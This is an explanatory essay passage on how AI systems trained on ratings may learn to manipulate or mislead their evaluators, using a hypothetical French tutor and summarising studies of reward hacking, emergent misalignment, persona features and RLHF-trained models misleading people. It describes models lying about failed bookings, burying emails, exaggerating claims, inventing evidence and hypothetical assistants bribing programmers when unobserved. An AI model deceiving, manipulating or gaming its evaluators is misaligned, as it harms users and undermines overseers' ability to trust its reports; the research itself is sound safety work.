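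In each of these cases where misconduct spread, the training encouraged some form of it. The basic tutor learns only to teach well, so its situation is more favourable. If one-sided answers also earn it higher ratings, its training partly resembles the cheating runs.

### A goal, a habit or a character

One possible explanation for the spread of misconduct is the usual one for the CoinRun results, that the model learned a goal and pursued it in a new situation. A model that had learned to get high scores by any means might well frame a colleague if doing so seemed likely to raise its score.

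Some models do respond to what they stand to gain. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) had two copies of a model divide 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claimed to value them. If both value the tokens at 50 and say so, each gets half, but a copy that claims 150 instead gets 100 × 150/(150 + 50) = 75. The researchers varied the penalty for exaggerating, and five of the six models lied less as it rose. The sixth, a Llama model, hardly responded.

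A goal of getting high scores doesn't explain the inoculation results so easily. The model cheated and was rewarded both with and without the extra instruction, but its later behavior differed between the two cases. It also doesn't explain why a model trained on insecure code would talk about taking over the world, since the model wasn't rewarded for that.

The model could instead have learned a habit tied to particular circumstances. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a clear case in two small Qwen models, again involving scoring software. The models cheated almost every time during training, when the prompt included a certain sentence, but almost never cheated when the researchers removed that sentence for the test. The mouse was much less selective, since it went to the corner in any maze. A habit tied to particular circumstances doesn't easily explain emergent misalignment, which spreads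 to conversations that look nothing like the training.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, favour a third explanation. They think a language model learns in pretraining to portray many characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that reply to that request. Someone who gives a customer insecure code without saying so is probably careless or malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person in general. If the customer asked for insecure code, the same reply only shows that the Assistant follows instructions. They compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

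*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, as long as their values stay the same. The Assistant's persona might be pieced together from many speakers, with values that nobody chose for it.

### Evidence for and against the character explanation

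The best support comes from studies of the networks' internal activity. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identified a pattern of activity called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a model misbehave more, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Marks and colleagues point out that the same pattern is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters, so the training seems to have drawn on something the model already had. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, examined four open models and found that misalignment training strengthened patterns related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening a single pattern in a well-behaved model produced misaligned replies up to 62% of the time.

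When they then looked for the source of these patterns, they found that training on documents written by people didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers made from the same content did. A plausible reason is that an answer given in the Assistant's place is much stronger evidence about the Assistant than a document about someone else. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that assistants do pick up traits from characters in stories if those characters resemble them. After a model trained on stories in which friendly, helpful characters talked about crows in certain situations, its assistant also talked about crows in those situations. This would also explain why the documents Tice and colleagues used, which were about AI systems, had such a strong effect.

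Jose and Stastny's main experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that learning to cheat leads to other misconduct because cheating suggests a bad character. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then endorsed cheating when questioned and defended that view in debates. If cheating no longer suggested a bad character, learning to cheat shouldn't have led to other misconduct. But the model ended up worse than the one that hadn't been trained on the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55.

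Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the existing link between cheating and misconduct instead of replacing it. Documents that created a new link between cheating and a set of ethical views did work as intended, and models that learned to cheat then expressed those views. A model's associations with a behaviour may therefore matter more than its stated views on that behaviour. A tutor that gives a good answer about respecting students' standards might still associate pleasing answers with flattery, and flattery with deceit.

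Models may also lack a stable character when it comes to manipulation. Zaman and colleagues put six models in a range of settings, such as debating, selling a product and rating job candidates, and ranked them by how manipulative they were when told that manipulation was allowed. A model's rank in one setting barely predicted its rank in another. The average correlation was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. For example, the most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative as a seller.

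Correlations across only six models are very imprecise, and the settings measured quite different things. One recorded how little a player contributed to a shared pot, which is selfish but hardly manipulative. A character can also behave differently in different situations, as an honest shopkeeper may bluff at poker. But if the character explanation can fit any pattern of behaviour, it predicts very little, so its proponents need to specify beforehand which situations will bring out the manipulation.

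*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained models to show a trait such as sycophancy on one kind of request, then measured how often the trait appeared on other kinds. Across several families of models, the relationship between the rate on the trained kind of request and the rate on another kind was probit-linear. The rates fall on a straight line once each percentage is converted to the matching point on a bell curve, where 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. If the converted rate for a new topic were always 1 lower than for French, a tutor that flattered students in 84% of French lessons would do so in 50% of lessons on the new topic, and one that flattered them in 50% of French lessons would do so in 16%.

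A regular pattern would help developers whatever its cause, even if that cause were a widely shared habit. But developers can use the pattern only after measuring the trait in training, and a tutor trained with a fixed evaluator has no chance during training to show that it would change someone's standards.

### What each explanation predicts for the tutor

Suppose the French tutor is a language model, and its frozen evaluator gives slightly higher ratings to one-sided answers about grammar drills, as in the earlier example. The tutor learns to give them. It could have learned to seek high ratings, to give that type of answer, or to portray a flatterer who tells students what they want to hear. These would lead to different behaviour after release:

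| Situation after release | Goal of high ratings | Habit of one-sided answers | Character of a flatterer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speech in favour of rough French would raise total ratings | Gives the speech | Keeps teaching as before | May give the speech |
| The speech would lower total ratings | Declines | Keeps teaching as before | May give it if the student wants to hear it |
| A chemistry lesson with different instructions | Seeks high ratings there too | Mostly gives balanced answers | Flatters the student there too |
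| A student asks about an essay that the tutor forgot to mark | Lies if lying would raise ratings | Answers as it did before training | More likely to lie |

The essay question is a good way to tell a habit from a character, because the tutor's training included nothing about forgotten essays. The developers could tell a character from a goal by varying how much the tutor would gain from lying. A tutor that sought high ratings would lie only when lying would raise its ratings, while a flatterer might lie just to avoid disappointing the student.

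Developers could also test the character explanation by training two tutors on the same one-sided answers. In the first tutor's lessons, the student asks only for the arguments against drills, perhaps to prepare for a debate, while in the second tutor's lessons the student asks for an honest opinion. If the character explanation is right, only the second tutor should become more dishonest elsewhere.

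The character explanation gives more reason for hope when the training rewards only good teaching. A patient, accurate teacher is a familiar character, and such teachers don't usually persuade their students to stop caring about the subject. The tutor might therefore refuse to give the speech even though no rating ever discouraged it. The habit explanation also predicts that the tutor wouldn't give the speech, but only because it had never done so before, which is less reassuring.

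These explanations can overlap, because a character can have goals. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character accounts for, and they describe two extreme views. In one, the network is like a computer running a simulation, and only the simulated character has goals. In the other, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant as an actor would, for as long as that serves those goals. If the second view were right, a tutor could portray a kind teacher throughout its training and still give the speech once doing so served the network's goals.

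### Different starting odds

Pretraining doesn't change the argument that ratings can't distinguish between attitudes that earned the same reward. But it can change the starting odds of those attitudes, which may be very different from the 5:3:2 in the earlier example.

Pretraining also allows more of the training to count as evidence about which character the model is portraying. Suppose the odds start at 9:1 that the tutor is a conscientious teacher rather than a flatterer. Asked for an honest opinion of grammar drills, a conscientious teacher would give a one-sided answer 10% of the time and a flatterer 80% of the time. If training reinforces two such answers, and each shifts the model's portrayal of the tutor as it would shift an observer's opinion, the odds become 9 × 0.1² : 1 × 0.8² = 0.09 : 0.64, or about 1 to 7. Two answers can therefore reverse the odds, even if no lesson gave the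 tutor a chance to change anyone's standards. If the student had asked for one-sided answers, both characters would have given them and the odds would have stayed at 9:1.

Networks don't follow Bayes' rule this neatly, as the experiment with 56,000 documents shows. But language models still differ from the small agents. Nothing in the CoinRun agent's training connected running right with anything outside the game, whereas a language model may connect a one-sided answer with what it has read about people who give such answers.

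The starting odds probably also differ between models. In another test by Zaman and colleagues, a model sorted a product manager's emails after being told that messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints, would count against its performance. The Claude model almost never buried those messages, even when its instructions permitted manipulation, but four of the other five models often did. *CogManip* (2026) compared 13 models in longer conversations and found that four of the most capable were also the most manipulative. GPT-5.4 was an exception, and the researchers think this suggests that post-training may be able to make a capable model less manipulative. These tests compare finished models, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from pretraining.

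Pretraining's advantage could shrink as developers use more reinforcement learning. In a web forum discussion of *The persona selection model*, an essay by Marks and colleagues, a commenter said that whether this would make models less like characters was an especially important question. The comment refers to *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which training for action eventually uses more computing power than pretraining. A tutor trained mostly to earn high ratings might keep little of the teacher character it had learned from text. Its attitude toward influencing students would then depend more on which proxies its training rewarded, as the mouse's choices depended on where it had found cheese.

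## How influencing an evaluator differs from missing a coin

The coin in CoinRun is worth 10 points no matter what the agent does on the way to it. A student's ratings of an AI tutor are less dependable, because the tutor can change the student and therefore how the student rates it.

### A failure that raises the score

The CoinRun agent loses the reward when it runs past the coin, so anyone tracking its score can see that something is wrong. The French tutor's ratings for the lesson rise from 8.0 to 9.6 when it gives its speech in favour of rough French, so a company that watched only the ratings would think the tutor had improved. Further learning from those ratings would strengthen the behaviour, whereas the tree-chopping agent recovered because its reward collapsed.

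Shah and colleagues advise developers to monitor a model after release, so they notice goal misgeneralization before it becomes catastrophic. To catch unwanted influence, developers need a measure that the influence doesn't raise.

Standard tests can miss influence aimed at a few people, as they did with the therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained. Adding safety examples to the training improved such chatbots' test scores without making them much less harmful. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a similar testing failure. A model trained on 80 exploitable tasks misbehaved far outside those tasks, but an automated audit found it about as aligned as it had been before the training.

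Developers could also have a second model read the conversations. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, such a model recognized open encouragement of harmful habits but could miss subtler steering. In one setting, a chatbot's booking tool failed, and users gave the chatbot bad ratings if it admitted this, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers retrained it, discarding conversations that a second model judged harmful, it learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

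A more promising approach is to wait for the outcome before rating the assistant. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared two shopping assistants based on Llama-3-8B. One learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulation of what happened next. In both cases, a larger language model played the customers and supplied the ratings.

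The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one assistant or the other. Each person needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could learn about features only by asking the assistant. The participants decided whether to buy and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return what they had bought.

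| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 for buying a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. A product with the feature scores higher the closer its price is to the lowest available, up to 1.

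The two assistants received about equal first ratings. The second rating revealed the difference because the television lacked 8K resolution, whatever the assistant had said. It also depended on people still wanting that feature, which they did because the assistant had changed only their beliefs about the products. If it had persuaded them that sharp pictures don't matter, they might have stayed satisfied after the television arrived. A student who has come to think that rough French is enough could likewise remain satisfied for years.

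Developers could instead keep a frozen copy of the student's original standards and use it to monitor lessons after release. A large failure would then be easy to see, but the copy would also give lessons low scores when the student had changed their mind for good reasons.

### Before, after and on reflection

Both definitions of goal misgeneralization require the policy to fail by the intended standard. In CoinRun, that standard is the same before and after the agent acts. The tutor's speech changes the student's standard, so whether the tutor has failed can depend on whether the developers use the standard the student had before the tutor spoke or the one the student had afterward.

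After the speech, the student gives 1.0 to everything. These are the totals for a lesson of 10 turns:

| What the tutor does | By the standard before the speech | By the standard after the speech | Ratings received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches well throughout | 8.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Gives the speech, then teaches well | 7.8 | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| Gives the speech, then teaches badly | 3.3 | 10.0 | 9.6 |

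Giving the speech and then teaching badly is a clear failure by the earlier standard and a complete success by the later one. But teaching well throughout is also a complete success by the later standard, so neither standard alone favours the speech. The speech raises the ratings only because the ratings switch from one standard to the other after the first turn. The developers can therefore object to the speech without deciding which version of the student is right.

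They can't always avoid that decision. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by every standard the person could come to hold. Their example is Bob, who starts out wanting no conspiracy theories but would come to want them all the time. Most people would side with the earlier Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same rewards can make the influence look desirable. Suppose instead that Bob hates the exercises his physiotherapist recommends but would come to value them after a few weeks. Many people would then side with the later Bob.

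The earlier standard can also be the worse one. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging the unhealthy ways of thinking a user endorsed at the start, even if he would soon have questioned them himself.

Asking what people would want on reflection seems fairer than automatically using their earlier or later standard. A student who goes to Lyon and can't make herself understood may wish the tutor had kept correcting her. Another, who only wanted to order meals on holiday, may be glad she stopped worrying about the subjunctive. By this test, the speech was a failure in the first case and possibly a service in the second. But developers can't easily measure what a student would want on reflection before the trip, and the tutor can influence that too. If everything she knows about learning languages comes from the tutor, she will partly repeat what it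 told her when she reflects.

The choice of standard also affects whether the failure counts as goal misgeneralization or reward misspecification. With a frozen evaluator, the training ratings fit two descriptions of the objective. If the developers meant "satisfy the student's original standards", a tutor that gives the speech has misgeneralized. If they meant "get high ratings from the current student", the tutor is doing what they trained it to do, and they chose a poor objective. If they wanted only satisfied customers, the tutor has succeeded.

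The same difficulty arises with a real model, InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculate that its training questions were mostly innocent ones, for which an informative answer was always good. That would make the advice a case of goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the fault was in the reward. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed with each other on such questions. Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided.

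Developers usually try to correct goal misgeneralization by training in more situations, and reward misspecification by changing the reward. The tutor's developers would need to do both. Adding lessons with persuadable students would help only if the developers had also decided which of the student's standards should determine the score.

### A means that many goals can use

The CoinRun agent runs right whether or not it gains anything by doing so. An AI system would more often influence people as a means to some other goal, and Shah and colleagues' two hypothetical assistants show how much that goal can vary.

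The scheduling assistant lies to Alice about vaccines to get a restaurant booking instead of the video call she wants, though its goal has nothing to do with anyone's opinions. The programming assistant bribes programmers to click "merge" once it is confident that its overseers won't notice. The programmers may still think the code is bad, so the assistant doesn't need to change their standards.

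The scheduler also doesn't clearly have any of the three attitudes toward influence. It isn't averse, and it isn't approval-maximizing, because it would persuade Alice even if she rated it lower afterwards. It might be indifferent in the sense that it doesn't value changing her mind for its own sake, but this doesn't protect Alice, because it still values the restaurant booking that follows. The agent that Farquhar and colleagues designed is indifferent in a stronger sense, since it also gives no weight to what it could gain through the change.

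We only need to ask whether the CoinRun agent learned to run right, or something similar, to predict whether it will miss the coin, but predicting whether a tutor will influence its students requires considering every goal that influence could serve. Suppose the tutor has a 2% chance of having learned each of 20 proxy goals, and half of those goals would sometimes give it a reason to persuade a student. The probability that it learned one of those ten is 20%, even though each is unlikely.

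On the other hand, a tutor with a reason to influence someone must also recognize that influence would work and find it easier than the alternatives. Developers can therefore also prevent influence by making it ineffective. A tutor that had learned to value long lessons might persuade students to stay, but it would have no reason to if every lesson lasted exactly an hour. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, would keep running right even if it had nothing to gain.

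Most people want a tutor to help students learn, but not to get its ratings by making them easier to please. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate interference. They want agents not to use delicate things, such as a person's preferences, as a means to an end. They compare this to asking judges to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. A ruling may still have such consequences, but they shouldn't be the judge's reason for it.

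No reward for outcomes directly teaches this constraint, because the constraint never raises the tutor's score. If the tutor can't influence anyone in training, it scores the same with or without the constraint. If influence is possible and raises the score, the constraint lowers the tutor's score by 9.6 − 8.0 = 1.6 points per lesson. If influence lowers the score, a tutor without the constraint avoids it anyway.

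But a reward doesn't have to depend only on outcomes. A rater who reads the lesson can give the speech a low score for being manipulative, however happy it makes the student. A language model may also have learned from its pretraining text that good teachers don't behave this way. Raters can penalize only what they recognize, though. The speech about rough French is fairly easy to spot, while the one-sided answer about grammar drills looks like an ordinary answer. A tutor trained on these ratings might learn to avoid only the obvious methods, as the booking chatbot did when it replaced lying with discouragement.

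### Swaying a rater within one exchange

A policy can almost always influence its evaluator at least slightly in training, because even a single answer can change what raters believe before they score it. A rater who wants correct French throughout the lesson may still give full marks to a confident explanation of a rule that doesn't exist.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training makes models better at misleading human evaluators. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to score well with the reward model.

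The first task was to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A Llama-2-7B model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a reward model based on general preferences between chatbot answers, and once with one based on judgements of similar arguments. The second task was programming, where the reward depended only on whether a program passed the problem's two easiest tests. This imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

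People judged the models only before and after this training. For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions. They gave 35 evaluators three minutes per answer and 10 programming students ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

| Training reward | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
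|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became hardly any more accurate. With the general reward model, accuracy fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The trained model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted itself less when defending them. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the evaluators' errors in judging programs, since they spent slightly longer on those from the trained model.

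If these results hold, they are highly relevant to the French tutor. The training rewards were fixed and the models never interacted with the evaluators during training, yet what the models learned still misled people. Wen and colleagues also warn that developers may not notice the problem when they check examples, because the examples can mislead them too.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the first task never received the passage, so these models could score arguments on whether they sounded good but not on whether they were true. The language model received only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In their own runs of the original setup, the trained model gave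 the same letter (A or B) about 98% of the time.

The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer Llama model and providing the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after training in the original study. When they kept the newer model but withheld the full passages, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result may also have depended on the older model.

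According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators often lack information too. The critics answer that the original paper never mentioned this and that a developer would normally treat it as a bug. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, the training with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. They did find that the programming setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

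The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It does much less to weaken the narrower claim that a model will learn to be persuasive if its evaluator can't check what it says and the model can't easily find the right answer. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on true correctness misled people far less often, which also suggests that the evaluator's weaknesses caused the misleading behavior. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the assistant had the correct information about the products, but the simulated customers couldn't see it. The assistant trained on immediate ratings still learned to make false claims, such as saying that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

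Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will score its answer, so only tactics that work on most raters can benefit it. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and the model can adapt to this. In their experiments, one or two replies were enough for the chatbot to influence the user. Training with a reward model fitted to paid raters' judgements should therefore produce general habits of persuasion more than ways of targeting particular people.

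### Which evaluators are really fixed

A frozen reward model comes fairly close to satisfying the premise that the policy could never influence its evaluator, but developers often train it on judgements of the same policy's earlier answers. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show in *Alignment Tampering* that if a policy's better answers also share a bias, the reward model can learn to prefer that bias, and freezing the reward model afterwards preserves the preference.

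How close other setups come depends on what the policy can still change:

| Evaluator during training | What the policy can still change |
|---|---|
| An answer key or a thorough set of tests | Nothing in the evaluator |
| A frozen reward model that scores each reply separately | Whether it scores a false claim as true, but not its standards |
| A frozen language model that reads the whole conversation | Possibly how it rates later replies, because earlier text can affect its judgement |
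| A person who rates one reply | The person's beliefs, and perhaps their standards for that reply |
| The same person over many lessons | The person's beliefs and standards |
| A reward model that developers keep refitting to the policy's answers | The standards of the next version |

An answer key fits the premise best, but tasks like comforting someone or advising them whether to keep learning French don't have one. For tasks like these, the closest practical setup is a frozen reward model that scores each reply separately and has the information to check factual claims.

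If the French tutor's evaluator is of this kind but can't check grammar, the tutor can learn that a confident, invented rule scores as well as a correct one. It then practices persuading an evaluator that its answers are right, but not changing what the evaluator counts as a good answer. With a real student, it could use the same skill to do both.
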